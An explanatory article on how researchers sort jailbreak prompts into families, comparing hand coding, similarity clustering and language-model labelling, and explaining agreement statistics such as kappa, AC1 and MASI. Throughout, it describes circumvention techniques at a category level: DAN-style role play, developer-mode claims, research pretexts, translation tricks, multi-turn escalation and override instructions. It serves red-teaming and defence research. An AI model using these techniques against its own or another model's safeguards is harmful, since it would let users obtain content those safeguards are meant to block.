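# Grouping jailbreak prompts into families: hand coding, clustering and labelling by language models

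## What is a family of jailbreak prompts?

A jailbreak prompt is a text written to make a language model answer a request that its safeguards are meant to block. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decline certain requests, such as those for malware or weapons, and often add filters as well. Users began sharing ways around these safeguards on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Researchers have since gathered thousands of these prompts, including 1,405 that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected from about a year of posts for *Do Anything Now*.

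Many jailbreak prompts resemble one another. The best known, which circulates in many versions, instructs the model to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who has no rules to follow. Anyone who wants to know how many kinds of jailbreak prompt exist, or whether a defence covers all of them, has to group the prompts first. A family is a group of prompts that a study treats as being of one kind, whatever its criterion. Researchers have formed families by reading the prompts and coding them, by computing which texts are similar, and by having a language model name the techniques. The word "family" means rather different things across these studies, so it helps to look at the parts of a prompt before grouping it with others.

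### Template, payload and technique

Most jailbreak prompts combine a reusable template, such as a story about a character without rules, with a payload, the forbidden request that the user places in it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious prompt as an "exploit" (its word for the template) joined to a payload. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates a jailbreak prompt *p* from the query *q* that follows it.

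In that notation the "jailbreak prompt" is the template alone, and Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) use the term the same way in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. They collected 78 jailbreak prompts and combined each one with 40 forbidden questions, which produced 3,120 complete texts to send to the model. Someone who sorted those texts without knowing their origin might group them by template and find 78 families, or by question and find 40.

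People usually share templates with the slot left empty. When Piet and colleagues re-examined 2,674 prompts from Shen's collection, they found 866 templates with no payload and only 72 with one. Another 1,036 were single-purpose texts, often long role-play stories aimed at explicit content, which nobody could reuse for a different request. Such texts can hardly be divided into template and payload, because the story is the request. Where the two parts are distinct, a program can separate them. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, did so with 95% accuracy after seeing a few worked examples.

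A technique is one way of getting past the safeguards, such as role play, a claim to special privileges, or a coded spelling that filters miss. Some papers call it a tactic, pattern or strategy. The technique is found mainly in the template and doesn't depend on any particular wording. While designing a jailbreak test, MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, found that each attack mechanism can take many surface forms, and concluded that it needed several variants per category to avoid bias.

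Not all researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of such attacks, defines a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training. By these definitions, an attack that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, while a role-play story sent to a model with no application around it is a jailbreak. Many attacks are both. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) counts even getting a Spanish translation tool to answer in Hindi as a jailbreak. Two studies of "jailbreaks" may therefore differ in their families simply because they include different texts.

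### Technique and harm

In a prompt that uses role play to obtain malware, role play is the technique and malware is the harm, and a user can change either one while keeping the other. Rao and colleagues call the two "orthogonal dimensions" and list each separately. They order techniques by the level of language involved, from spelling tricks up to persuasion and role play. Their harms are leaked information, content that violates the system's ethical principles, and loss of performance.

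People who build tests make the same separation. MLCommons presents its results in a grid of hazard categories and attack types. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes filling such a grid mechanically, by combining every tactic in a pool with each of 28,000 plain requests.

Technique and request are harder to separate in prompts that users wrote for their own purposes. The role-play stories that Piet and colleagues set aside tended to be requests for explicit content, so the two usually occurred together in that part of the collection. Comparing whole texts doesn't show whether such prompts are similar in technique or in request.

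Published lists of categories also mix technique with other features of an attack. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes for jailbreaks and injections. They could map 779 to at least one of their own six classes, which describe how an attacker builds the text. The other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel through which the text reaches the model. The split is rough because they sorted other people's categories by their own scheme, but it suggests that nearly half of the existing categories describe something other than technique.

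In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) argue for sorting jailbreak prompts by technique. They argue that many deployed filters rely on categories of harm, but in a conversation of several turns the harm may become explicit only near the end, so a harm label gives little information about the steps that led there. They group techniques that share a mechanism into seven "families". They also write that role play is the basis of "several prominent prompt families", where the word seems to mean lineages of text like the DAN prompts. Both uses are natural, so a reader could easily miss the change in meaning.

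### Six prompts and three groupings

Two prompts can be "of the same family" because they were copied from the same text, use the same technique, or ask for the same thing. Six invented prompts illustrate how much these meanings differ.

Prompts A and B differ by only a handful of words, and both have the model play the same fictional character, who ignores all rules. C uses the same idea in entirely different words. D uses the character from A and B in mostly new text, and also claims that the model is running in a developer mode with its restrictions off. E presents its request as research. F asks for the answer in another language. E and F contain the same chemistry question, which a model should refuse to answer, while the other four each contain a different request.

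| What makes a family | Resulting families |
| --- | --- |
| Copied from the same text | A and B; C; D; E; F |
| Using the same technique | A, B, C and D (fictional character); D again (developer mode); E (research pretext); F (change of language) |
| Asking for the same thing | A; B; C; D; E and F |

Grouping by copied text puts only A and B together. D is a borderline case because it takes its character from them, and somebody has to decide how much of the old text it would need to keep to count as a copy. Grouping by technique puts C with A and B, although it shares hardly a phrase with them, and separates E and F even though their payload is identical. Grouping by request puts only E and F together and separates even the near-copies A and B. Copied text and shared request both give five families, but the only families they have in common are C alone and D alone. Two papers that used these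 different criteria would therefore appear to agree if they reported only the number of families.

Grouping requests by harm category would make the last row coarser. Liu and colleagues wrote five questions for each of eight prohibited scenarios, so their 40 requests form 40 groups if sorted by question but eight if sorted by scenario. A category for dangerous substances would also put E and F in a group with other questions about chemistry.

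D is also awkward to classify because it uses two techniques, role play and claims of privilege. A single-label scheme gives each prompt exactly one category, so D has to go under one of these or into a separate category for combinations. Yu and colleagues have such a category, "Hybrid Strategies", and *JailBound* (2026) has a similar one in its list of attack types. A hybrid family is odd because its members may have no technique in common. D would share it with a prompt that combined a research pretext with a change of language.

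A multi-label scheme lets a prompt have as many categories as apply, so D counts under both techniques. Liu and colleagues, who allow multiple labels, grouped their ten patterns into three broad types. They report that 97.44% of their prompts involve pretending, 17.96% privilege escalation and 6.41% attention shifting, which adds up to almost 122% because some prompts count under more than one type. The drawback is that families overlap, so a prompt may not belong to just one. Still, combinations are common enough that forcing one label loses a good deal of information. Among the 4,663 injection templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from public benchmarks, the median one used three techniques.

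Even researchers who all sort by technique can put the same prompt, such as E, in different families. Liu and colleagues file research pretexts under pretending, together with role play, and Giarrusso and colleagues likewise put academic framing in one family with impersonation and fiction. Yu and colleagues place research pretexts under disguised intent, next to prompts that pass the request off as a joke, and keep role play separate. Two of these teams would therefore put A and E in the same family and the third would separate them, though none of them has misread the prompt.

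### Three ways of forming families

In hand coding, people sort the prompts using a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and rules for assigning prompts to them. Researchers often develop the codebook from the prompts they are studying. In the study by Yu and colleagues, three researchers separately read the prompts and proposed categories, then compared and revised these until they agreed on a final codebook. Two coders then applied it to the 448 prompts in the collection. The great strength of hand coding is that people can recognise that A and C share an idea. However, coders may interpret the same text differently, and every added prompt takes them more time.

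Grouping by computed similarity starts without any categories. A program measures how alike the texts are and groups those that are close. Shen and colleagues used edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. This would group A with B but almost certainly leave out C. Another measure uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Embeddings might group C with A and B, but the payload is part of the meaning too, so they may well also place E near F because both are about chemistry. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a general-purpose embedding arranges texts by topic, payload and domain, so they removed the payloads from their templates before embedding them. With either measure, the groups have no names, and somebody has to read a few members of each to work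 out what they share.

In the third method, a language model labels the prompts. Researchers can give the model a codebook and ask which categories apply to a prompt, or they can let it name techniques that no list contains, as in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). Damianakis and Psounis had a model return every technique on their list that it found in a text and quote the words that showed it. As a check, the first author labelled 300 texts without seeing the model's answers. A model can label far more prompts than a team of coders can, but what the prompts in a family have in common depends on the model's instructions, and the labels may not describe techniques at all. *The Art of the Jailbreak*, for example, uses a majority vote of six language models to sort the plain requests, without the tactics, into types of cyberattack. A chemistry question fits none of those types, so E and F would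 presumably both go under "Others", along with every other request unrelated to computers.

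## How do researchers sort jailbreak prompts by hand?

Researchers who sort jailbreak prompts by hand have mostly borrowed their methods from the social sciences, where people often have to sort interviews and other unstructured text into categories. The basic method is open coding, in which a researcher reads the prompts and attaches a short label, or code, to anything that seems worth noting, without a list prepared in advance. Several people usually do this separately so that they don't influence one another. They then compare codes, discuss their differences, merge codes that overlap and split those that are too broad. They recode all the prompts using the revised list of codes, called a codebook, and keep revising and recoding until the codebook stops changing.

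Inductive thematic coding works in much the same way but has two levels, because researchers also group their codes into broader themes. "Inductive" means that the codes and themes come from the material rather than from a theory. Researchers who use grounded theory also produce categories, but they want to explain an activity as well, including why people take it up and what comes of it. After open coding, they do axial coding, in which they group the codes and work out how the groups are related. Then, in selective coding, they settle the final categories and arrange them around one central phenomenon.

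Studies of jailbreak prompts follow these procedures rather loosely, and the shortcuts affect which families come out.

### Starting from an existing list

Liu and colleagues studied 78 prompts, all from one website, Jailbreak Chat. Three of the researchers sorted them by what the paper describes as open coding, though they started with eight patterns taken from an online guide to prompting. Each researcher separately assigned the prompts to these patterns, and the three then met to settle their differences and discuss how to improve the list. They refined the categories, merging some and adding others, and then classified all the prompts again. They compared the results, reached a consensus, and ended up with ten patterns.

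They then grouped the ten patterns into three types according to the intention behind the prompt:

- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but still asks for an answer to the forbidden question. Its patterns are character role play, assumed responsibility and research experiment.
- Attention shifting changes the task as well, for example from answering a question to continuing a story. Its patterns are text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation.
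- Privilege escalation tries to remove the restrictions outright. Its patterns are superior model, simulated jailbreaking and "sudo mode", named after a command that gives a computer user administrator rights.

Starting from a guide saves work, but readers who have eight patterns in mind will tend to see those eight. Liu and colleagues don't say which of the final patterns came from the guide, so it's hard to tell how much the prompts changed the list. The sizes of the patterns suggest that the list fits the prompts unevenly. Each prompt went through 25 test runs per scenario, and the run totals for each pattern imply that 70 of the 78 prompts use character role play, 62 use assumed responsibility and ten use a superior model. The other seven patterns have one to three prompts each. A team that started from the prompts alone might well have split the 70 role-play prompts into smaller groups,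 and might not have made a separate pattern for a single prompt about translation.

Those figures add up to 156 labels, or two per prompt on average, and most of the doubling comes from prompts labelled as both character role play and assumed responsibility. All prompts with either pattern count as pretending, and only 76 prompts do, so at least 56 must have both. Two patterns that occur together so often may be one technique under two names. A prompt shows assumed responsibility if it "prompts ChatGPT to assume responsibility", a definition that gives another team little help in telling the two patterns apart.

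The boundary of the pretending type is also open to argument. Only two of the 78 prompts fall outside it. One puts the forbidden question inside program code and asks for the likely output, but it opens by inviting ChatGPT to imagine the code. The other asks ChatGPT to simulate a developer mode. A different reader could have counted both as pretending, and the type would then cover all 78 prompts and no longer help to tell them apart.

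### One category per prompt

Yu and colleagues gathered their 448 prompts from a wider range of sources, including Reddit, Discord, GitHub and two prompt-sharing websites. They removed duplicates and prompts with negative votes, but kept every version of much-revised prompts such as DAN. A category can therefore be large either because people kept reworking one template or because many people had the same idea.

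They used inductive thematic coding, with categories as the themes and patterns as the codes. They had no official starting list, but some of their pattern names, such as text continuation and program execution, also appear in the earlier study by Liu and colleagues. Both teams may have seen the same thing in the prompts, or the names may already have been in use. The two coders who applied the final codebook reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.873.

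The table shows the resulting categories and where the six invented prompts from the previous section would probably go. The user uses a character without rules in A, B and C, adds a developer mode in D, claims a research purpose in E and asks for another language in F.

| Category | Patterns | Prompts (of 448) | Invented prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disguised intent | Research and testing; joking pretext | 10 | E |
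| Role play | Defined persona; imagined scenario | 141 | A, B, C |
| Structured response | Language translation; text continuation; program execution | 42 | F |
| Virtual AI simulation | Superior mode; opposite mode; alternate model | 218 | none |
| Hybrid strategies | Any combination | 37 | D |

Only F is straightforward. A, B and C are role play, with a defined persona, if the character is human, but virtual AI simulation, with an alternate model, if the character is an AI. An AI character would also put both of D's techniques under virtual AI simulation, because developer mode is a superior mode. A coder would then have to decide whether two patterns from one category make a hybrid. The definition of the hybrid category mentions combinations of "strategies or patterns", which suggests that they do, but the example that Yu and colleagues describe combines two different categories. There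 is a smaller doubt about E, because its pretext might be research in chemistry. Their short definition covers any claim that the goal is research, but their fuller description is about investigating what language models can do.

The hybrid category also makes it harder to count techniques. Four categories can combine in 11 ways, and the published totals don't show which combinations the 37 hybrids use. Ten prompts are labelled only as disguised intent, but any number of the hybrids might use it too, so the total could be from 10 to 47. Yu and colleagues released their prompts, but another team would have to reread the hybrids to find the total.

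Only 8% of the prompts in this collection are hybrids, whereas at least 56 of the 78 prompts (72%) coded by Liu and colleagues have more than one pattern. Both teams took prompts from Jailbreak Chat, so differences in the texts probably don't explain the gap. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues' codebook has no pattern for assumed responsibility, which accounted for most of the double labels in the earlier study. Their coders may also have ignored a minor technique when another dominated the prompt. The share of prompts counted as hybrids depends heavily on what the codebook treats as a separate technique.

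### Categories from linguistics

A list built from collected prompts can only contain techniques that somebody has already used. Liu and colleagues expect that there are other ways past the safeguards that they don't know about, and call for a "top-down" taxonomy, perhaps modelled on the classification of malware. Yu and colleagues found patterns they hadn't seen before when they asked 92 people to write jailbreak prompts.

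Rao and colleagues did work from the top down, though they turned to linguistics and not to malware. They complain that earlier classifications are often ad hoc. Their own five levels borrow terms from linguistics, though only by analogy:

- Orthographic techniques change the script, spelling or encoding of the text.
- Lexical techniques rely on particular words or strings, including odd strings that a program has found by trial and error.
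- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit the structure of a sequence of words, for example by leaving a sentence unfinished so that the model completes it.
- Semantic techniques depend mainly on what the text means, as with a plain instruction to ignore earlier instructions, or a series of misleading examples.
- Pragmatic techniques depend on context beyond the literal meaning, and include pleading, disguising one task as another, and role play.

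A scheme like this can include techniques that nobody has tried yet. It doesn't have to start from a collection of prompts, and Rao and colleagues released 3,700 test prompts made from templates. However, the levels are hard to keep apart, because every prompt has spelling, words, structure and meaning. Rao and colleagues count an attack as semantic when meaning plays the most important part in it, which leaves much to the reader's judgment. When they sorted techniques from an earlier study, they put poems and imposed writing styles under both the orthographic and the pragmatic level.

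The scheme also reveals very little about how the prompts that users share differ from one another. Rao and colleagues class DAN and its many variants as pragmatic, and most of the role play and simulated AIs in the other two collections would presumably fall on the same level.

### Asking the attackers

Another way to find categories is to ask the people who write the prompts. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been getting language models to misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each interviewee to suggest others. After the first interview, they also asked people to demonstrate an attack on screen. They stopped when further interviews added little to their categories.

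This is the fullest use of grounded theory in the field, and the coding took four rounds. First, two of the authors coded three interviews together. They then invited one of the interviewees, whose knowledge they valued, to join them as a third coder, and the three divided ten more interviews among themselves. Next they coded two more interviews together and wrote descriptions of many of the codes. Finally, the first author coded the remaining 13 alone. This produced 265 overlapping codes on more than 2,000 passages, which they clustered into 16 categories.

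Most of these categories concern topics such as motives, metaphors and community. To list the techniques, the researchers went back to the passages coded as strategies or tools, named the approaches described there, sorted them, and reread the passages to check that the descriptions matched what the interviewees had said. The final list has 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five broad groups: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing, and "stratagems". The researchers named the strategies themselves but took most of the technique names from the interviewees.

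Some of the techniques leave no trace in the text of a prompt, so a collection of prompts would never show them. Interviewees described regenerating the answer until a usable one appeared, starting a fresh session to clear the model's context, and raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. But interviews are a bad basis for counting, so the list that Inie and colleagues compiled can't show which techniques are common. They mostly avoid numbers on principle, because they want to map what people do, including techniques that only one person uses. Their list also comes from a fairly small circle of people who shared their attacks openly.

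The categories depend heavily on the kind of material being sorted. According to Inie and colleagues, Yu and colleagues sorted the attempts of their 92 participants into three themes: asking directly, imitating existing prompts, and designing prompts with the help of an AI. These themes describe how participants arrived at a prompt, while the categories in the table above describe the finished text.

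Attackers can also do the labelling themselves. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, employed experienced red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They produced 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts. The red teamers labelled each successful attack with a tactic from a list that had grown over dozens of commercial projects, and added a note on the choices they had made. They could name only one dominant tactic, even when an attack combined several, so these labels don't record combinations either.

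An attacker who labels their own prompt knows what it was meant to do, which a later reader would have to guess. But two attackers may use the same label for different things, and self-labelling has no built-in step that would reveal this. Li and colleagues describe reviewers who judged whether the model's answer was harmful, not whether the tactic was labelled correctly.

### Annotating whole conversations

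Giarrusso and colleagues also worked with conversations, but labelled them afterwards. Their attackers were 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had a two-hour session with Minerva, a language model trained on Italian and English. The sessions produced 1,364 conversations, with about three attacking prompts in each. The researchers drew their scheme from published lists and refined it using the students' attacks. It has seven families, divided into techniques and sometimes sub-techniques, and the researchers noted which earlier categories each family corresponds to.

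The researchers say only that they annotated the conversations manually and designed the annotation to capture combinations. They don't say how many annotators there were, whether more than one person read each conversation, or how they settled disagreements, and they report no agreement score. The labels might reflect a careful consensus or one person's judgement.

An annotator has more to decide when labelling a conversation than a single prompt. In incremental poisoning, as Giarrusso and colleagues call it, the user starts with innocent requests and works up to the harmful one. An annotator who looked at each turn separately could easily miss the technique, because it lies in the order of the requests. The largest families are impersonation and fiction (696 conversations) and conflicting goals (624). Each label applies to the whole conversation, so if a conversation has both, the user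 may have combined the techniques in one prompt or given up on one and tried the other.

Two extra categories cover conversations that the scheme leaves out. In 110 conversations the students simply asked for what they wanted, and 51 relied mainly on ready-made strings from automated attacks. The remaining 1,200 or so average nearly two families each.

### Judging what a prompt is for

The best argument for reading prompts is that someone has to judge what their writers were trying to do. A request for an answer in another language may come from a person who speaks that language, or from someone who expects the answer to look harmless to a filter and plans to translate it back, as Yu and colleagues describe in their translation pattern. The wording of the request could be identical in both cases, so a reader decides by looking at the rest of the prompt. The three types that Liu and colleagues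 use depend even more on purpose, because they separate pretending from attention shifting by whether the prompt's intention has changed. Counting shared words or characters wouldn't reveal a change in intention.

Coders have to infer a prompt's purpose, sometimes from little evidence. To explain how role-playing games differ from story continuation, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model is aware of being asked a forbidden question in the first but may not be in the second. Coders can't check this by reading the prompt. Attackers themselves are often unsure why something works. One attacker interviewed by Inie and colleagues rejected the idea of a toolbox and spoke of a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. Coders can probably identify a device that is visible in the text, such as a character or a claimed mode, more reliably than they can explain what it was supposed to do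 to the model.

Reading is also slow. The 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues collected average 293 words each, or about 131,000 words in total. Three readings to build the codebook and two to apply it come to about 650,000 words, not counting any rereading of individual prompts. That is manageable for 448 prompts but hardly for 100,000. A team can save time by dropping the second reader, as Inie and colleagues did for the last 13 of their 28 interviews. Late changes to the codebook add more reading. If a team first notices a technique in prompt 400, it has to go back through the previous 399, because nobody was looking for that technique when they coded them.

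## What do inter-annotator agreement scores show?

Inter-annotator agreement scores show how consistently two people put the same prompt in the same family. Adding a second reader roughly doubles the work of applying a codebook. The plain percentage of matching labels overstates the coders' consistency, because two people who picked categories at random would still agree some of the time, and quite often if both used one category for nearly everything. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

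### Correcting for chance

The version for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of prompts to which both coders gave the same category. Expected agreement comes from multiplying, for each category, the share of prompts that one coder put there by the share that the other coder did, then adding up the products. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

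Suppose two coders sort 100 prompts into role play and everything else, and agree on 92 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen. Its last row gives AC1, an alternative to kappa explained below.

| | Even split | Mostly role play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both coders choose role play | 46 | 91 |
| Both choose something else | 46 | 1 |
| Only the first coder chooses role play | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second coder chooses role play | 4 | 4 |
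| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the even split, each coder chooses role play for 50 of the 100 prompts. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. When nearly all the prompts are role play, each coder chooses it for 95 of them, and expected agreement rises to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Observed agreement is still 0.92, but kappa falls to (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

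Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more coders. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of coders who agree on a prompt, averaged over the prompts. If two of three coders choose role play and the third doesn't, one pair in three agrees. Expected agreement is calculated from how often the coders as a group used each category. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and researchers can choose a measure of distance so that two similar labels count as a smaller disagreement than two very different ones.

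Papers often describe these scores in words. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cutoffs are a convention. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) calls anything over 0.6 "almost perfect" but then describes its own score of 0.68 as substantial.

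### When one technique dominates

One type can easily dominate a collection of jailbreak prompts, and kappa can then be low even when coders agree on almost every prompt. Liu and colleagues classed 76 of their 78 prompts as pretending. Suppose two coders had each placed two prompts outside that type, but only one of those prompts was the same. They would have agreed on 76 of the 78 prompts, with a kappa of 0.49. If they had picked two entirely different pairs, they would still have agreed on 74 prompts, but kappa would have been just below zero.

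In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five judges decided whether each prompt called for working code or only for security knowledge. In one set of 320 prompts, they unanimously chose code every time. The study reports a kappa of 1.000 for this set, but the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the 1 is a convention. In another set, the consensus label was also code for all 473 prompts, yet kappa was −0.001. Two or three dissenting votes on separate prompts, out of 2,365 votes, would be enough to produce that figure. The study rightly attributes it to a lack of variety in the labels rather than to disagreement.

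The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 to avoid this collapse. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of prompts that the coders put in the first category. The estimate is 0.5 for an even split and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven. For the mostly role-play prompts, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives an AC1 of (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.91. AC2 is a weighted version that gives partial credit when coders choose neighbouring codes, so it suits graded codes such as "absent", "partial" and "full".

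An AC1 of 0.91 is a fair description of coders who nearly always gave the same label, but it would mislead anyone interested in the rarer techniques. Nine of the 100 prompts were put outside role play by at least one coder, and the two coders agreed on only one of those nine. Kappa is low because the coders could hardly tell the exceptions from the rest. For a collection like this, it makes sense to publish the counts along with both scores.

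Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, planned for this problem before any coding began. Two coders from outside their team used a manual to record whether documents about AI evaluations described precautions against models having already seen the answers. For one precaution, which the documents rarely mentioned, the coders agreed on 79% of 29 documents, with a kappa of 0.00 and an AC2 of 0.89. Angulo and colleagues interpret this as agreement that the precaution was absent. It appeared too rarely to show whether both coders would recognise it when present.

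An item can score low on both kappa and AC2. The documents commonly reported separate results by subgroup, but coders agreed on this item 45% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18 and an AC2 of 0.43. Angulo and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.6 in advance and concluded that outsiders couldn't yet code the item reliably.

### What the published figures measured

The kappa of 0.873 that Yu and colleagues report measures how consistently two coders applied a finished codebook to jailbreak prompts, not whether the three researchers who developed the codebook had independently thought of the same categories. The description of the coding leaves open whether the two coders were among those three. If they were, they may have relied on shared understandings from the team's discussions that aren't in the codebook.

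If each coder's totals for the five categories were close to the published ones, expected agreement was about 0.35. A kappa of 0.873 then implies that the coders agreed on about 92% of the 448 prompts and disagreed on about 37. Raw agreement was the same in the two invented cases, where kappa was 0.84 and 0.16. This estimate assumes that the score refers to the five categories. Yu and colleagues don't say whether it refers to those or to the ten patterns, which would be harder to agree on.

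A single score also doesn't show where the disagreements were. Thirty-seven disagreements would not be a serious problem if they were spread evenly over the collection. But the hybrid category happens to contain 37 prompts and disguised intent only ten, so the coders could have disagreed about most of the prompts in either category and still reached nearly the same kappa.

Shen and colleagues report a higher figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, for a much simpler decision. Three people decided whether each prompt was a jailbreak, in a sample of 200 that users had marked as jailbreaks and 200 ordinary ones. They didn't sort the jailbreaks into families, so the figure doesn't measure how reliable the study's families are. It implies that the three disagreed on about 22 of the 400 prompts. Kappa is also higher because the sample is evenly balanced. Only 9.28% of prompts in the full collection are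 jailbreaks. If labellers disagreed equally often on both kinds of prompt, kappa for a sample with that mix would be around 0.8.

Shen and colleagues used this check to catch prompts that users had wrongly tagged as jailbreaks, and took the score as support for their data. But the score only compares the labellers with one another. If all three had judged the same 50 tagged jailbreaks to be ordinary prompts and agreed on the rest, they would have agreed perfectly, even though their labels implied that a quarter of the tags were wrong. The useful figure would be how often the labellers agreed with the tags.

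Liu and colleagues report no agreement score. They acknowledge that subjective judgement could affect their results, and cite their coding procedure, which ended in consensus, as the safeguard. But the final labels don't show how often the researchers disagreed at first. They may have disagreed about two prompts or about 40 and still agreed on all 78 after discussion. An agreement score is informative only if the team calculates it from the labels people gave before the discussion.

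More recent work on jailbreaks reports agreement scores, but often for decisions other than which family a prompt belongs to. For *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators judged whether a model's response answered the malicious question. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two annotators judged the outcome of jailbreak attempts from the full response. For *The Art of the Jailbreak*, two people chose the type of cyberattack, and the paper gives their agreement only as a percentage.

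| Study | What the annotators decided | Annotators and sample | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | Which kind of jailbreak prompt it is | 2 annotators, 448 prompts | Cohen's kappa 0.873 |
| Shen and colleagues | Whether it is a jailbreak prompt | 3 annotators, 400 prompts | Fleiss' kappa 0.925 |
| *JailMeter* | Whether the response answers the request | 3 annotators, 100 responses | Fleiss' kappa 0.86 |
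| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Whether the attempt succeeded | 2 annotators, about 120 attempts | Cohen's kappa 0.80 |

Only the first row of the table concerns technique. Readers could easily misapply the kappa of 0.8 to 0.9 for "jailbreak annotation" to grouping prompts into families, for which the table has one score from one pair of coders.

### Scoring several labels at once

Cohen's kappa assumes one category per prompt, which some teams ensure with a rule. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assigns each attack to whichever of 17 mechanisms is dominant, and gives reproducible classification as one reason. The rule prevents overlapping labels, but people can still disagree about which mechanism dominates. *CTI2TTP* (2026), a study of attack techniques in cyber threat reports, lists a similar problem among its main sources of disagreement. Annotators differed over which action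 was primary when a sentence described two.

If prompts can have several labels, the simplest approach is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. This shows which techniques coders recognise reliably, but a single disagreement can sharply lower the kappa for a rare label. Only one of the 78 prompts in Liu and colleagues' collection has the translation pattern. If a second coder had missed it, kappa for translation would have been zero, although the coders agreed on the other 77 prompts. Averaging across labels can hide a low score, since nine labels at 0.9 and one at zero still average 0.81.

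*Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) reports several measures of agreement together. Two annotators independently coded 179 systems entered in language-processing competitions, using five fields that could each take several labels. The average kappa across labels ranged from 0.852 to 0.963 depending on the field. The paper also reports the lowest kappa for any label. Kappa was lower for rare labels, and the paper notes that the average can obscure this.

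Pooling all the yes-or-no decisions to calculate one kappa is misleading. In Angulo and colleagues' study, kappa for the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, but the pooled kappa was 0.46. Observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.759 whether pooled or averaged across items. Kappa rose because pooling mixed items that were nearly always absent with items that weren't, which lowered the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554. Pooling a common jailbreak technique such as role play with 30 rare ones would raise kappa in a similar way.

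A stricter measure is how often the coders chose exactly the same set of labels. In *Beyond Free-Form Generation*, this ranged from 0.749 to 0.944. Exact matches become less likely as the codebook grows. If coders agree on each of ten labels 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across labels, they give identical sets to only about 60% of prompts.

Set-based distances give partial credit. Take the invented prompt D, which combines a fictional character with a claim that the model is in developer mode. Suppose one coder labels it as role play and privilege escalation, and the other only as role play. They fail on exact match, although they agree about half of what is there. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels they share by the number that either used, which gives 1/2. MASI, short for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies the Jaccard index by a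 second factor:

- 1 if the two sets are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks
- 0 if they have nothing in common

For D the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so the distance is 2/3. If the second coder had chosen role play and research pretext, the Jaccard index would be 1/3, and the second factor would also be 1/3 because each coder would have used a label that the other didn't. The distance would then be 8/9. Researchers can put these distances into Krippendorff's alpha to get one score corrected for chance. The factors are a judgement about how bad each kind of mismatch is, so a MASI-based alpha isn't comparable with an ordinary kappa.

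### When coders divide the material differently

Scores tend to be much lower when coders have no shared list of labels. In *TeXFix-Bench*, Venkateshmurthy (2026) studied faults that stop documents written in the typesetting language LaTeX from compiling. He and a second coder separately labelled the same 168 faults in their own words. He used 22 labels and the second coder used 120, many of them for only one fault each. At least 98 of the second coder's labels were not among his 22, so the two could have given the same label to at most 70 faults.

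Venkateshmurthy then used written rules about synonyms to map both sets of labels to 18 categories. Observed agreement was 0.41 and expected agreement 0.11, which gives a kappa of 0.34. He attributes this score mainly to the difference in granularity, and argues that merging labels afterwards can't make up for labelling at different levels of detail.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Suppose one person labels a set of jailbreak prompts "role play", and another labels them "cruel scientist", "late grandmother" and "pirate captain". Anyone could merge the three into role play, and the difference would disappear. Merging fails when the finer label describes a different aspect of the prompt, such as "promises a reward". Some of the remaining disagreements in the LaTeX study were of this sort. A coder could label the same fault as an undefined command, which is the symptom, or a missing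 package, which is the cause. The two coders differed both in how finely they divided the faults and in what they thought a category should describe.

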